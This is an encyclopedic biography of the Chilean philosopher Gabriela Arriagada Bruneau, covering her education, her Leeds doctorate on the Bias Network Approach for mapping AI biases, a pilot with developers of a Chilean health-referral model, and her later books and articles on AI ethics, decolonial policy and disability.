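# Gabriela Arriagada Bruneau: career and work in AI ethics

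## Education, doctoral years and university post

Gabriela Arriagada Bruneau is a Chilean philosopher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and data. She is an assistant professor at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile (UC) in Santiago, jointly appointed in its Institute of Applied Ethics and its Institute of Mathematical and Computational Engineering, according to her university staff page. She is also a young researcher at the Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (CENIA), Chile's national AI research centre.

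Her main subject is algorithmic bias, a systematic skew in an AI system's data, design or use that can disadvantage some people. If a company trains a recruitment program on past hiring decisions that favoured men, for example, the program may favour men too. Writers on the subject disagree about whether bias is bad by definition. Arriagada Bruneau separates the statistical question of whether a system is biased from the ethical question of whether people are treated justly, which she calls fairness. She also argues for a sociotechnical approach, which means studying an AI system together with the people, institutions and resources that shape it and are shaped by it. In the recruitment example, that would include the managers who chose past hires as the model of a good candidate.

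### Degrees and scholarships

She studied philosophy at UC from March 2012 to December 2014. Her undergraduate thesis, which Alejandra Carrasco supervised, was a critique of Peter Singer's concept of a person. Singer, an Australian moral philosopher, uses the word only for beings that are aware of themselves as existing over time, so he counts some animals as persons but not newborn babies. Over the next two years she taught at UC and briefly at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, and took a diploma in bioethics.

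From September 2016 to September 2017 she took a master's in philosophy at the University of Edinburgh, where David Levy supervised her thesis on whether we have moral obligations to future people. In it she examined the moral vagueness of future environmental scenarios. The journal *Veritas* published her article with the same title as the thesis in 2018. Her work on AI began with her doctorate, which she started at the University of Leeds in December 2018.

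The Chilean state paid for both degrees abroad through its Becas Chile scholarship programme. Arriagada Bruneau's current CV lists two full awards covering fees and living costs, one for the master's (2016–2017) and one for the doctorate (2018–2022). *The Bias Network Approach* (2024), her doctoral thesis, also gives the file number of the doctoral award, which the funding agency could check. Her CV is the only source for the master's award and for the supervisors of her two earlier theses. *Gabriela Constanza Arriagada Bruneau*, a profile on the website of Chile's research agency, ANID, also gives the years of her degrees (2014, 2017 and 2025). However, the profile places the University of Leeds in Chile, which suggests that its entries were submitted without being checked.

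### The first doctoral project

Arriagada Bruneau's doctorate began as a different project from the one she finished. Her University of Leeds profile as a doctoral researcher gives the thesis title as "An Ethical Framework for Bias and Fairness in Data Science". The profile includes an article from 2020, so this was still the plan in 2020 or later. Her supervisors were Vincent Müller, a philosopher at the Technical University of Eindhoven who also belonged to Leeds's Inter-disciplinary Applied Ethics Centre, and Mark Gilthorpe of the Leeds Institute for Data Analytics.

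She objected that data scientists mostly answered unfairness with technical "de-biasing" and used "bias" as little more than the opposite of "fairness". She claimed that bias belongs to a different category from unfairness, so AI systems, algorithms and datasets "cannot be unfair, but merely biased". In practice, an analyst can correct a skewed dataset without asking who is responsible for the skew, what they should have done, or where an injustice began. She expected an independent idea of ethical fairness to bring those questions back. She planned to end the thesis with guidelines for people who work with data.

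The separation itself is sound. A weather dataset that leaves out most of the rainy days is biased but wrongs nobody. Conversely, a firm's payroll records can be complete and accurate, with no statistical bias, yet a program that uses them to set new salaries will continue an old pay gap between men and women.

It does not follow that a system cannot be unfair, since one thing can have two different properties, just as a person can be both tall and left-handed. Arriagada Bruneau's conclusion needs a further premise, presumably that only someone who can answer for an action can be unfair. Her stress on responsibility and judgement suggests that she had something like this in mind. This is a reasonable account of conduct, but it fits badly with how people judge rules and procedures. An exam is unfair if half the pupils never had the chance to study the material, even if the examiner made an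 honest mistake, and people can call it unfair without thinking that the exam is a moral agent. A program that ranks patients for appointments seems more similar to the exam than to the examiner.

She could reply that "an unfair exam" is shorthand for something the school did to its pupils. That reply has the advantage of stopping developers and managers from blaming the machine. It works less well when the harm results from many small decisions by people who each acted sensibly, because the pupils still have a grievance but the shorthand has no culprit to refer to. Her wording on the profile is also inconsistent. She writes there that biased data make AI systems "discriminatory against minority groups", and a system that can be discriminatory can surely be unfair, unless "discriminatory" is a purely statistical word.

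In her finished thesis, Arriagada Bruneau kept the distinction between bias and fairness but loosened her conclusion. She still holds that the two should be "conceptually independent", but she also writes about ensuring "that AI systems operate fairly", which implies that fairness can apply to systems. Her view of bias also changed. In the first project, bias was something a system "merely" has. In the thesis, she treats it as morally undesirable and describes AI biases as systematic departures from justified norms with unfair, inaccurate or epistemically flawed results. Because this description includes unfairness, the two ideas are no longer wholly independent, although on this account a bias can still be inaccurate without being unfair to anyone.

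The thesis title and supervision also changed. In a CV from March 2024, Arriagada Bruneau (2024) called the thesis "Beyond bias: a sociotechnical approach to analyse biases in AI" and listed Rob Lawlor as its supervisor. By August, her CV still listed Lawlor but used the final title, "The Bias Network Approach", with a long subtitle about a sociotechnical way of helping AI developers see biases in context and deal with them. The title no longer included "fairness" and now mentioned developers. In the Bias Network Approach, developers use guided discussion and diagrams to map how biases and their causes connect.

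In *Gabriela Arriagada Bruneau*, her profile on the online philosophers' directory PhilPeople, Arriagada Bruneau writes that Lawlor supervised her dissertation and that Gilthorpe co-supervised it "in earlier stages". She does not mention Müller. The evidence for Müller's part in the supervision is the Leeds profile on the university's website.

### Work with the Leeds data analysts

Gilthorpe's institute gave her technical training that few philosophers get. In July 2019 she attended a summer school on causal inference that the Leeds Institute for Data Analytics ran with the Alan Turing Institute, the British national institute for data science and AI. Causal inference is the study of how to tell whether one thing causes another, often when nobody can run an experiment. The summer school covered directed acyclic graphs, which are diagrams where an arrow from one variable to another means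 that the first directly affects the second, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point.

An analyst uses such a diagram to decide which variables to hold constant. Suppose poverty makes people more likely both to miss medical appointments and to fall ill. Missed appointments and illness will then be correlated even if neither causes the other, and comparing patients of similar income removes the false link. Holding the wrong variable constant can create a false link. If two conditions that are unrelated in the population both send people to hospital, they will appear related in data from hospital patients alone. The technique matters for work on bias because a gap between two groups can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

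She added a course in Python for data analysis in the spring of 2021. In her thesis she thanks Gilthorpe, Peter Tennant and Georgia Tomova for teaching her data analysis and causal inference. The first publication from this collaboration was "The ethical imperatives of the COVID-19 pandemic: A review from data ethics", which she wrote with Gilthorpe and Müller, both supervisors on the first project, and published in *Veritas* in 2020. She presented it that November at a meeting of Eindhoven's AI institute.

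Arriagada Bruneau then co-wrote two conference abstracts with Tomova, Tennant and Gilthorpe. She was first author of "The dangers of causally unaware ethical frameworks for health data", which appeared in 2021 in a supplement to the *Journal of Epidemiology and Community Health*. Tomova led the other, "Distinguishing the transparency, explainability, and interpretability of algorithms", for the American Causal Inference Conference of 2022. The second title matches a plan from Arriagada Bruneau's first doctoral project, where she had complained that people discuss these three concepts under the heading of fairness without distinguishing them. Because the abstracts are short, they are better evidence of whom she worked with than of a developed position. She also published an article with L. Arriagada on AI's role in creative processes in the journal *Odradek* in 2022.

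From January 2019 to March 2022, Arriagada Bruneau taught applied ethics seminars to mechanical engineering, computing and business students at Leeds. The topics included automated vehicles, whistleblowing and data ethics. In May 2020 she gave a guest lecture on bias and fairness to data science undergraduates at Eindhoven and Tilburg.

### The post at UC

The Institute of Applied Ethics was a new idea when she was finishing her teaching at Leeds. Juan Larraín, who later became its director, made the case for it in November 2021 in *Propuesta para la creación de un Instituto de Éticas Aplicadas* (Larraín, 2021), written at the request of UC's leadership. He pointed to public scandals in Chilean business, politics, government and religious life, and to dishonesty in universities. He thought the pandemic and Chile's political and social crisis, which began in October 2019, had made the need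 more urgent. He also cited UC's duties as a Catholic university and discussions in its Centre for Bioethics in 2015 and 2016.

AI had a small place in Larraín's plan, appearing in brackets after "technology" in a long list of priority topics that ranged from the family and gender equity to the environment, business and work with animals. The proposed structure mattered more for Arriagada Bruneau. Larraín wanted a core of full-time professors, plus others appointed jointly with other faculties, because he thought applied ethics needed both philosophical argument and knowledge of a particular profession. Her post closely follows this plan, with an engineering institute as the partner.

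ANID dates her full-time post as assistant professor from 2022 but doesn't give the month. Her seminars at Leeds ended in March of that year and her regular teaching at UC began in September, so she probably took up the post between those months. Frankfurter Buchmesse's *Gabriela Arriagada*, a speaker's page from the Frankfurt Book Fair, also lists her at both institutes while she was still a doctoral candidate. Organisers usually get such notes from the speaker, so the page adds little independent evidence, but the employer's statement is enough to confirm the post itself.

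From September 2022 to July 2023 she co-taught her first UC course, a general one on current problems in applied ethics. She taught the introductory unit in the first year and the unit on AI and data in both years. Since March 2023 she has taught ethics to undergraduates in data science and statistics. The teaching combines readings with laboratory sessions, assignments and practical projects, on topics such as privacy, bias, justice and explainability (whether someone can explain intelligibly why a system produced a given result). In August 2023 she started a course on responsible data science for the online master's in that field, and in August 2025 one on ethics for computer science undergraduates. She also teaches AI ethics in a master's in applied ethics. These details come from her CVs and course descriptions, which are good evidence of what she set out to teach but not of what students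 learned.

Since March 2023 she has headed a planned diploma in the ethical evaluation of algorithms, which seems never to have started. Her CV of March 2024 listed it as starting that year, the August version listed it as starting in 2025, and the current one lists the starting date as still to be confirmed.

### Finishing the doctorate

Arriagada Bruneau completed her doctoral thesis while working full time in Santiago, some years after her scholarship ended. The title page is dated February 2024, but she still described herself as a doctoral candidate that August. Her current CV puts the end of the doctorate in January 2025. Simon Kirchin examined the thesis for Leeds, and Olya Kudina of Delft University was the external examiner.

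The last date comes from the online repository that holds Leeds theses, which lists Arriagada Bruneau (2024), *The Bias Network Approach*, as deposited on 18 March 2025. The entry confirms Leeds as the awarding university and Lawlor as supervisor. Arriagada Bruneau deposited the file herself and may have entered some of those details, but the repository is a university record and the best evidence for the degree outside her CV.

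The dates fit the usual order in Britain, where a candidate submits a thesis, defends it before examiners, makes corrections and then deposits the final text. She submitted the thesis in February 2024 and received the doctorate in 2025. The deposited text is later than the date on its title page, because it cites as already published an article that came out in 2025. The title may also have changed after that date, since her CV still used "Beyond bias" a month later, though she may not have updated the CV.

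## The thesis: mapping how biases connect

Arriagada Bruneau wrote her doctoral thesis for AI developers who want to deal with ethical problems but have little training in ethics. The thesis is mostly philosophy, but its second half includes a trial of the Bias Network Approach (BNA) with the developers of a Chilean health project.

### Three complaints about work on bias

She first criticizes technocentrism, the reliance on technical fixes for problems that are partly social or ethical. For example, if a predictive policing program sends too many patrols to minority neighbourhoods, its developers may rebalance the data, but this doesn't address the years of heavier policing that produced those data. She accepts that technical fixes can help, as when adding more darker-skinned faces to training data made facial recognition more accurate, and objects only when developers stop there.

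Arriagada Bruneau also complains, as she did in her first doctoral project, that people confuse bias with unfairness. She draws on a 2019 report by Whittlestone and colleagues, who noted that statisticians use the word "bias" differently from lawyers and psychologists. The confusion encourages what she calls a bias-centric view of fairness, where developers measure a bias, reduce it and conclude that the system is fair. She cites Jamie Brandon's warning that an analyst who "debiases" a model may hide a pattern that managers need to see to correct it.

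Her third complaint shapes the rest of the thesis. It concerns what she calls the isolationist approach to bias, which treats each bias as a separate fault tied to one stage of AI development. She noticed this approach while reviewing literature for a study of AI bias for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Her diagram of the development "pipeline" also comes from that work, and runs from defining the problem through collecting and labelling data to building, introducing and interpreting the model. Most authors placed a given bias at one or a few of these stages and proposed a remedy there. She worries that a team could correct its data and still meet the same bias later, because the cause lay in how it had defined the problem.

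The label "isolationist" is only partly fair to the earlier work. Saying where a bias enters does not imply that it stays there. Several of the 26 works behind her pipeline diagram include a feedback stage, where a system's results affect the data it later learns from, which connects stages. Draude and colleagues (2019), also among the 26, argued for a systemic approach to bias, and she built the BNA partly on their ideas. She describes a tendency in this literature but does not count how many works ignore the connections. Her criticism applies better to the correction tools, since most of them act on a single stage, though a narrow tool is a problem only if developers use nothing else.

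### A working definition of bias

Writers on AI usually sort biases into three kinds: societal (inherited from institutions and history), cognitive (errors in human judgement) and technical (faults in data or processing). They disagree about whether a bias is always bad.

For the negative view, Arriagada Bruneau relies on the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who describes bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A court that regularly gives one ethnic group longer sentences is biased in this sense. The philosopher Louise Antony uses the word neutrally for any tendency. She argues that people could not learn without biases, because they would have to consider every possible interpretation of what they saw. For Antony, a bias becomes harmful when the cue it depends on stops being reliable. If nearly all experts were once men, people may have learned to treat a deep voice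 as a sign of expertise, and that habit misleads them once many experts are women.

Some AI researchers go further and recommend certain biases. Pot and colleagues (2021) describe deliberately adding images of darker skin when training a program to detect skin disease as a good bias, and they support doing it. Arriagada Bruneau replies that this is a correction, because it makes the program more accurate for everyone. She also warns that biases introduced on purpose can have unpredicted effects once many people use a system.

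In her working definition, which she takes from Zhai and Krajcik (2023), a bias is a deviation from the truth that is systematic rather than random and leans for or against something. She applies the definition to individuals, groups and "other elements within the AI ecosystem". She recommends the negative view of bias for people using the BNA, on the practical grounds that developers who hear that some biases are good may overlook the risks. She does not claim to have refuted the neutral view.

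That is sensible advice for a workshop, but the disagreement with Pot and colleagues is mostly about a word, since both sides would allow the extra images. Her warning about unpredicted effects also applies to corrections, whatever people call them. The extra images also lean systematically towards one group and depart from the make-up of the population, so they could count as a bias under her own definition. Her other description of biases, as departures from *justified* norms, would exclude them, but developers then have to decide for themselves which norms are justified.

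### How a BNA session works

A BNA session is a conversation, not a checklist or an audit, in which a team of prompters questions the developers who make the main decisions about a project's methods. Prompters must come from outside the developer team but can work for the same institution. Arriagada Bruneau recommends people with a background in ethics, philosophy or the social sciences and experience of working across disciplines. In *A Bias Network Approach (BNA) to Encourage Ethical Reflection Among AI Developers* (2025), Arriagada-Bruneau, López and Davidoff add that at least one prompter should have technical training in AI. Claudia López is an informatics researcher at the Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María in Chile, and Alexandra Davidoff is a sociologist at University College London.

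In the preliminary stage, the developers describe their own training and experience, state the project's aims and any ethical principles behind it, and give the prompters a summary with the technical details. The prompters study the project and prepare open questions, often starting from a list of biases common at each stage of development. For a program that approves loans, they might ask what biases could arise in its decisions. They should avoid leading questions and be ready to set aside their prepared ones when the developers raise something unexpected.

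In the intervention stage, the prompters talk with the developers, ask how they made each decision, and draw the answers on a map laid out along the pipeline. Arriagada Bruneau chose the pipeline because developers already know it, though she accepts that real projects move back and forth between stages. The map shows societal, cognitive and technical biases in different colours. It also shows decisions by the developers or by outsiders such as a ministry, and material limitations such as a shortage of data, money or staff. Lines between these items mark direct causes or indirect influences. They lead to two kinds of outcome: what the model does before release, and what the whole system does once people are using it.

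The map should contain only what the developers identify. If the prompters think something important is missing, they can add it to a separate version.

In the follow-up stage, the developers update the map as the project changes and can ask for another session if new problems appear. The trial took each prompter about eight hours and the developer team about three hours.

The BNA map looks a little like the causal diagrams that Arriagada Bruneau studied at Leeds, but its lines record only what the developers believe. An analyst can often check a causal diagram against data, because the arrows imply that some variables should be unrelated once others are held constant. A line on the BNA map can help developers decide where to look for a cause, but they need other evidence to confirm it.

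### Who is responsible for what

Arriagada Bruneau also discusses the duties that come with the method, using a distinction from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. Backward-looking responsibility means answering for something that has already happened, while forward-looking responsibility means owing it to someone to see that something happens. For example, a developer who builds an appointment assistant for a hospital owes the hospital a working system and has duties to the patients who will use it.

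She does not blame developers for lacking expertise in ethics or sociology. But if they adopt the BNA, they must listen to the prompters, record their decisions, deal with the biases they can control and report the ones they can't. Developers who never use the method are still responsible for the effects of their work. Prompters must prepare properly, and she would hold them accountable if they could have done the job well but did not. Companies should check that their teams keep using the method and act on biases that appear after release. She wants universities to teach the BNA and professional bodies to endorse it.

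Arriagada Bruneau says that the prompters are there to support the developers and should not evaluate them. But she also says that they may need to report a team to its managers or to an ethics committee if it ignores critical advice. Developers who know this may be less open about their mistakes. The two teams could reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand on what would lead to a report.

A completed map is also a record of what a team knew. That helps anyone who later asks why a system caused harm, but it could put off a company that fears being sued. Arriagada Bruneau admits that a firm interested only in profit, which she nicknames "Evil Corp", would probably not adopt the BNA without legal pressure. She thinks stricter regulation and the value of customers' trust could lead such a firm to adopt it.

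### The waiting-list pilot

Chile's public hospitals keep a waiting list for conditions outside the state scheme that guarantees treatment by a deadline. In 2017, over 1.5 million people were waiting, and the average wait was more than 400 days. Báez and colleagues (2022) had built a language model that extracts seven kinds of information from doctors' and dentists' referrals, including diseases, body parts and medicines. Health officials could use the results to see which diseases have the most patients waiting. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of the right items it finds, was about 80 out of 100. The Ministry of Health had not yet used the model.

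Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues interviewed three of the developers: a researcher in applied mathematics and healthcare AI, a computer science engineer, and a dentist with expertise in medical informatics. The first session lasted two hours, and two of the three returned for a 90-minute follow-up. The interviewers sorted the transcripts into 46 codes, each for a bias or something related to one, and grouped the codes into seven themes. López helped design the study, and Davidoff helped with the analysis.

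The dental records show how the method works. The developers had asked 29 health services for data under Chile's transparency law, and 23 sent some. A service could refuse if the request would take too much time, and one developer recalled having "to beg". The team received 5,157,902 referrals, 88% medical and 12% dental, with 994,946 distinct diagnostic entries. The team kept only the 107,235 entries longer than 100 characters (about 11%) as candidates for annotation, which means marking by hand the items the model should learn to find.

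The team annotated 5,000 referrals, of which 2,933 were medical and 2,067 dental. Dental cases made up 41% of the annotated set, more than three times their 12% share of all referrals.

On the map, the developers traced this back to earlier decisions. They had few staff and could not get data from the ministry during the pandemic, so they accepted whatever the health services sent. The records varied widely in length and quality, which led the team to set the 100-character threshold. The developers included dental patients both because many people were waiting for dental care and because they had a dentist on the team and felt they should use that expertise. One of them said they had treated all this as "just data sampling" and not as part of building the model.

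The two decisions probably affected the dental records in different ways. The team's wish for balance added dental referrals, while the length threshold removed the shortest notes, which the authors say are more common in dentistry. The annotated set may therefore contain too many dental referrals overall but too few brief ones. Correcting only for the 41% would miss the shortage of brief referrals, which is a good reason to consider the decisions together.

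The high dental share is less clearly a bias in Arriagada Bruneau's sense. If the team needed about 2,000 dental examples for the model to learn dental vocabulary, the choice resembles the extra images of darker skin, which she calls a correction. If the main reason was that a dentist happened to be available, "bias" seems more accurate. The developers gave both kinds of reason. They could have learned more by retraining the model with a different threshold or dental share and comparing the scores, but the pilot did not include such a test.

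### Professional bias

The pilot's most original finding is about professional bias, a narrowing of attention that comes from a developer's training. One developer said that "the only thing we truly cared about was getting the best performance", meaning the F1 score, but also wondered how the best score would help a woman waiting to have her eyesight treated. The team had thought about fairness only in terms of performance figures. Arriagada Bruneau compares this to what Michael Davis, who writes on engineering ethics, calls "microscopic vision", in which a specialist sees fine detail that others miss but has to look up from the microscope to see anything else.

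The interviewers had based their questions on lists of biases in the literature. These lists rarely mention professional bias, so it is less likely that the interviewers suggested the idea to the developers. However, the developers did not use the term. The interviewers chose it to describe what they had heard, and they might have called the same remarks a cognitive bias. Arriagada Bruneau accepts that professional bias could be a cognitive bias, but thinks it deserves a separate name because people acquire it through training and daily work. The name is useful if it leads to a different remedy, such as adding someone from another field to the team.

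The model did worst on gynaecology, where one developer said it was right only about a third of the time. The developer had asked some physicians about the problem, and they said that midwives or nurses wrote most of these entries, often without a diagnosis, and that male doctors tended to use vague expressions such as "the region". This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one person's enquiries. Gynaecology might also have had fewer annotated examples, in which case the model would need more data as well as clearer notes.

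The authors also want researchers to pay more attention to material limitations. A shortage of money or data can cause bias, even though it is not itself a bias. One developer pointed out that Chilean municipalities fund primary care, so richer areas have better record-keeping systems. Arriagada Bruneau adds that some providers may keep part of their waiting list on paper to look more efficient. Developers could not learn about the patients missing from the data by adjusting the model.

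### What the pilot can support

The developers liked the method. One said the map helped them think clearly about a subject that had felt overwhelming, and another wanted to use it before collecting data and again when publishing results. They also realised they did not know who in the ministry would use the model. This may have been the most useful result for them, because the model was not yet in use and they still had time to find out.

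These are the reactions of three people, two of whom took part in the follow-up. Their team already had ethical concerns about its work, so it was probably easier to persuade than most. The developers were looking back at a finished model. They gave their opinions to the method's designers, which may have made them more polite. The study had no comparison group and did not measure any change in the model.

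Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues reply that the pilot was exploratory and that they do not expect its results to generalise. They chose a finished project because it was easier to study, and they planned further cases with other teams. This is a fair answer to complaints about the study's size, but it is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that using the network "leads to more transparent practices", since the developers had said only that they expected it to help. In the thesis, Arriagada Bruneau even sees "universal benefits" in the approach, which is too much to conclude from one team.

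The pilot also leaves open whether the map is necessary. One developer said the best thing about the session was having someone from outside ask questions, but later said that the interview and the map worked better together. The authors note that the BNA has much in common with the workshops of Lange and colleagues (2023), which help engineers question their assumptions. Researchers could test the map's value by giving similar teams the same conversation with and without it. The answer would affect the cost, because the method depends on outside experts. AI researchers and company representatives raised this concern at Arriagada Bruneau's seminars. She replied that the long-term benefits could far outweigh the initial investment, but the pilot did not measure those benefits.

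The further trials do not seem to have appeared yet. The Instituto de Éticas Aplicadas, her institute at UC, lists three research articles by her for 2025, and only the pilot paper is about the BNA. No one outside the original team seems to have published a test or detailed criticism of the method.

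## Books and later articles

Arriagada Bruneau's three books are for wider audiences than her thesis, and her recent articles are about Latin American policy, teaching and grief.

### Two introductions to AI ethics

In 2024, La Pollera in Santiago published Arriagada Bruneau's *Los sesgos del algoritmo* ("The biases of the algorithm"), a book for general readers. In her summary on PhilPeople, she asks how AI systems work, why transparency, explainability and privacy matter, and whether designers can prevent discrimination. She also asks whether personalised technology could better include sexual and racial minorities and neurodivergent people, such as autistic people.

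In the book, Arriagada Bruneau writes that each person has a *submundo*, a small world of their own. Traces of this world can end up in the data used to train AI systems, which then change that world. She thinks designers get closer to ethical and inclusive AI when their analysis includes the richness of these lives. For example, a recruitment program that scores eye contact in video interviews will mark down many autistic applicants unless its designers know why those applicants look away.

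Richer data also reveal more about people. If the program needs an applicant's diagnosis to score them fairly, inclusion conflicts with the privacy that Arriagada Bruneau also wants to protect. The designers could avoid this conflict by not scoring eye contact. They would need to understand autistic people's lives, but they wouldn't need data about any particular applicant.

*Ethics in Artificial Intelligence and Information Technologies* (CRC Press, 2025) is closer to a textbook. She wrote it with López and Marcelo Mendoza, a computer scientist who studies disinformation. According to CENIA, where all three are researchers, it is for students, researchers, professionals and the general public. The book presents a framework for bringing ethical principles into each stage of a project. It also covers recommendation systems, data privacy and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, sound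 or video made with AI.

A stage-by-stage framework is practical for a team running a project, but the team may miss causes of bias that connect the stages. Arriagada Bruneau sees the same risk in the isolationist approach to bias.

When CENIA launched the book, she said that responsible AI is not just desirable but "something inherent to AI itself". This makes more sense as a standard for good work, just as safety is part of designing a bridge. It can't be literally true, since a company can build a working system without thinking about ethics.

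### Uncovering what AI changes

She had given her reasons for that standard a year earlier in *Una mirada crítica a la ética de la IA* (Arriagada-Bruneau, 2024). It starts from a history by the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe, who divides AI ethics into waves. Early writers worried about superintelligent machines, and later ones turned to existing systems and drew up principles such as justice, privacy and transparency.

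Critics soon attacked these principles. Brent Mittelstadt compared AI with medicine, where similar principles work because doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have long-established professional norms and proven ways of putting principles into practice, and answer to courts and professional bodies. AI developers have much less of each. Thilo Hagendorff examined 22 sets of guidelines and objected that nothing happens to people who break them. Luke Munn called AI principles useless, and even dangerous, because they draw money and attention away from better approaches.

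Arriagada Bruneau accepts much of this criticism but defends the principles as a common language and a shared minimum. She replies to Hagendorff that ethics is meant to guide people, and that punishing them is a job for regulation.

Her own proposal begins with what Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio call the additivity fallacy, the mistake of thinking that adding ethics to AI produces ethical AI. Developers can't write justice into a program as they would a formula, but they can study the people, rules and machines around a system. There they may find what Tsjalling Swierstra and Hedwig te Molder call "soft impacts". An audit that looked only for errors would miss, for example, that facial recognition may change how much privacy people expect in the street, or that AI-assisted diagnosis may change how much patients value a human carer.

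To explain why people overlook such changes, she draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. He thought modern technology leads people to see everything as a resource to exploit, such as a river as a supply of electricity. He called this outlook *Gestell*, or enframing, and she sees it in the belief that technology is always the solution. In response, she proposes *desvelar ético*, or ethical unveiling, which means continually interpreting how AI can change social relations, power structures and people's understanding of the principles themselves. In practice, she wants better ethics teaching, regular reviews throughout a system's life, and forums that include the communities it affects.

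The proposal's main weakness is that it has no test of success. Two groups could study the same hospital program and disagree about whether it had made patients value human care less, and she gives them no way to decide who is right. Critics made a similar complaint about the principles, which they found too abstract to use. She asks other researchers to develop methods, and the BNA is a partial answer, but it maps biases rather than soft impacts.

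She also leaves a gap in enforcement, because she relies on regulation to compel people but says it will always lag further behind than ethics does. Until regulation catches up, a company that profits from ignoring her forums has little reason to attend them.

Heidegger adds less to the argument than his prominence suggests, since the facial recognition example works without him. His views also fit the argument poorly. He thought enframing was itself a way of revealing the world, and he doubted that people could escape it through their own planning, which is what training courses and review procedures are.

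### Teaching ethics

Her proposal depends heavily on education, and she has looked at how Chilean universities provide it. In *¿Cómo integrar la ética aplicada a la inteligencia artificial en el currículo?* (2024), she and Javiera Arias, an associate researcher at the Institute of Applied Ethics, examined curriculum documents and found that most higher education programmes did not list a course in AI ethics. They recommend teaching based on feminist work on science and data, which would bring more kinds of experience into the classroom. A review of documents can miss ethics taught inside a programming course, so their finding is mainly about what universities formally require.

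She then worked with C. Barahona and M. F. Rodríguez on *Exploring Students' Perceptions of Active Learning in Teaching Ethical Deliberation* (2025), which examines a "deliberative activity" meant to develop students' moral reasoning in an elective ethics course. Their summary on PhilPeople describes a pilot case study in which they qualitatively analysed an individual survey and a focus group.

This design can show how students experienced the activity and what they would change, but not whether they reasoned better afterwards. Students may enjoy a discussion and feel more confident without judging a case more carefully, and a frustrating discussion may teach them more than they realise. These students had also chosen an ethics course, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most. To measure learning, the researchers could have asked students to analyse a new case before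 and after the activity, and compared them with a group taught differently.

### An ethics for Latin America

Arriagada-Bruneau (2025) applies her demand for context to public policy in *Descolonizar la Ética de Inteligencia Artificial para Políticas Públicas Inclusivas*, an article on colonialism. Most ethical frameworks for AI come from the richer countries of the Global North, and she argues that they don't necessarily fit Latin American societies. She wants the region's communities and traditions of thought to shape the principles from the start, instead of imported ones being adapted later.

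She describes a region where good data are scarce, hardware is expensive and few women do AI research. In a regional index for 2024, women made up 14.17% of Chile's AI research authors, compared with 26.42% in Cuba. She also warns that people discuss diversity mainly in terms of gender, which hides disability, ethnicity, class and language.

Her account of Chile's debate on regulation draws on a study by Humeres and colleagues (2025) of 11 sessions of a Chamber of Deputies committee. Some speakers treated AI as a neutral tool, and the technology industry compared it to a hammer, which implies that the law only needs to deal with the people who use it. Some wanted Chile to follow the European Union's AI Act quickly and become a regional leader, while others feared the cost to local firms. Companies proposed voluntary ethics instead of strict rules, and social scientists replied that ethics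 should supplement binding law.

Arriagada Bruneau wrote a 2025 chapter with Abel Wajnerman and Pablo López-Silva on neurotechnology, devices that record or alter brain activity. They describe how, in 2021, Chile became the first country to discuss a constitutional amendment and a bill on the misuse of these devices. The amendment passed quickly, but the bill was still under discussion.

Her most persuasive examples come from *Not My AI*, a project by the researchers and activists Paz Peña and Joana Varón, who mapped 24 public-sector cases in six countries. One is Chile's Sistema Alerta Niñez, which predicts which children are at risk of having their rights violated. Peña and Varón argue that it puts poor families under surveillance. Another system, in Argentina and Brazil, was meant to predict teenage pregnancies. Peña and Varón want governments to ask whether to use such systems at all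 before trying to make them less biased.

Arriagada Bruneau turns to the philosopher Jonathan Piedra for an alternative basis. Piedra argues that the usual principles, such as autonomy and transparency, reflect an individualist outlook. He suggests drawing on *Sumak Kawsay*, or "good living", a tradition from Ecuador and Bolivia that stresses community, interdependence and harmony with nature.

A defender of the usual principles could reply that her worst examples already violate them. Anyone who believes in privacy and equal treatment can object to a government scoring poor girls on how likely they are to become pregnant. A principle's origin also doesn't determine whether it is right.

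Her best answer is that the usual principles let outsiders choose which problem to solve. An accurate, secure and transparent pregnancy predictor might pass many ethical checklists, even if the girls and their families wanted a clinic instead. This is a good argument for consulting people early, but it doesn't require *Sumak Kawsay*. She would need a case where that tradition and the usual principles lead to different decisions, and she doesn't work one out. An Andean tradition might also seem foreign to an Afro-descendant community in Brazil. She is aware of this danger and says decolonising ethics should invite dialogue, not become another universal doctrine.

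### Disability and the description of people

Her third book, *La violencia discursiva de los datos* ("The discursive violence of data"), is about disability, which she thinks the focus on gender hides. UC's press published it in 2025 in the series Filosofía Pública ("Public Philosophy"). In social theory, discursive violence usually means harm done through the way people describe and classify others. A school file that lists only what a disabled child can't do may lead teachers to expect little of her, even if every entry is accurate. The idea matters for AI because a system can only learn from what somebody chose to record.

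Davidoff (2025), her colleague on the BNA pilot, gives an example of that choice in a separate essay, *Pensando sobre IA en la inclusión de la discapacidad*, which considers autistic children who become overwhelmed in class. Under the medical model of disability, which looks for a deficit in the person, developers might collect data on the children's bodies to detect these episodes and change the children's behaviour. Under the social model, which looks for barriers around the person, they might collect data on the classroom to find and reduce what triggers the episodes. They could also ask the whole school community, including the autistic children. Davidoff doesn't think any of these approaches is inherently bad, but a system that measures only the children's bodies can't identify a trigger in the classroom, such as noise.

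More data would not solve that problem, because the data describe the wrong thing. The classroom system needs different categories, which autistic people should help to choose. Davidoff's example of self-driving cars that failed to stop for people in wheelchairs is different, because those cars lacked inclusive training data and needed more examples. Calling both cases "violence" would draw attention to the harm but could hide this difference in remedy.

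She has continued this work since the book. According to her CV (Arriagada Bruneau, 2026), she has led a project since July 2025 on AI and the autonomy and dignity of people with mental or cognitive disabilities. It starts from *Dignitas infinita*, the Vatican's 2024 declaration on human dignity. A paper with Wajnerman on autism as a "neural environment" does not seem to have appeared yet. In August 2026 her university staff page still listed it as under review, along with papers on learning analytics (the use of student data to study and improve learning) and on the body's role in thinking and its importance for AI in education.

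### The case against griefbots

Arriagada Bruneau has also written about machines that people treat as companions. In a 2025 chapter with N. Larrondo, she argued that sex robots, chatbots and AI assistants with female identities often reproduce traditional ideas of femininity and serve men's fantasies. Her paper with the philosopher José Araya is about griefbots, chatbots that imitate a dead person.

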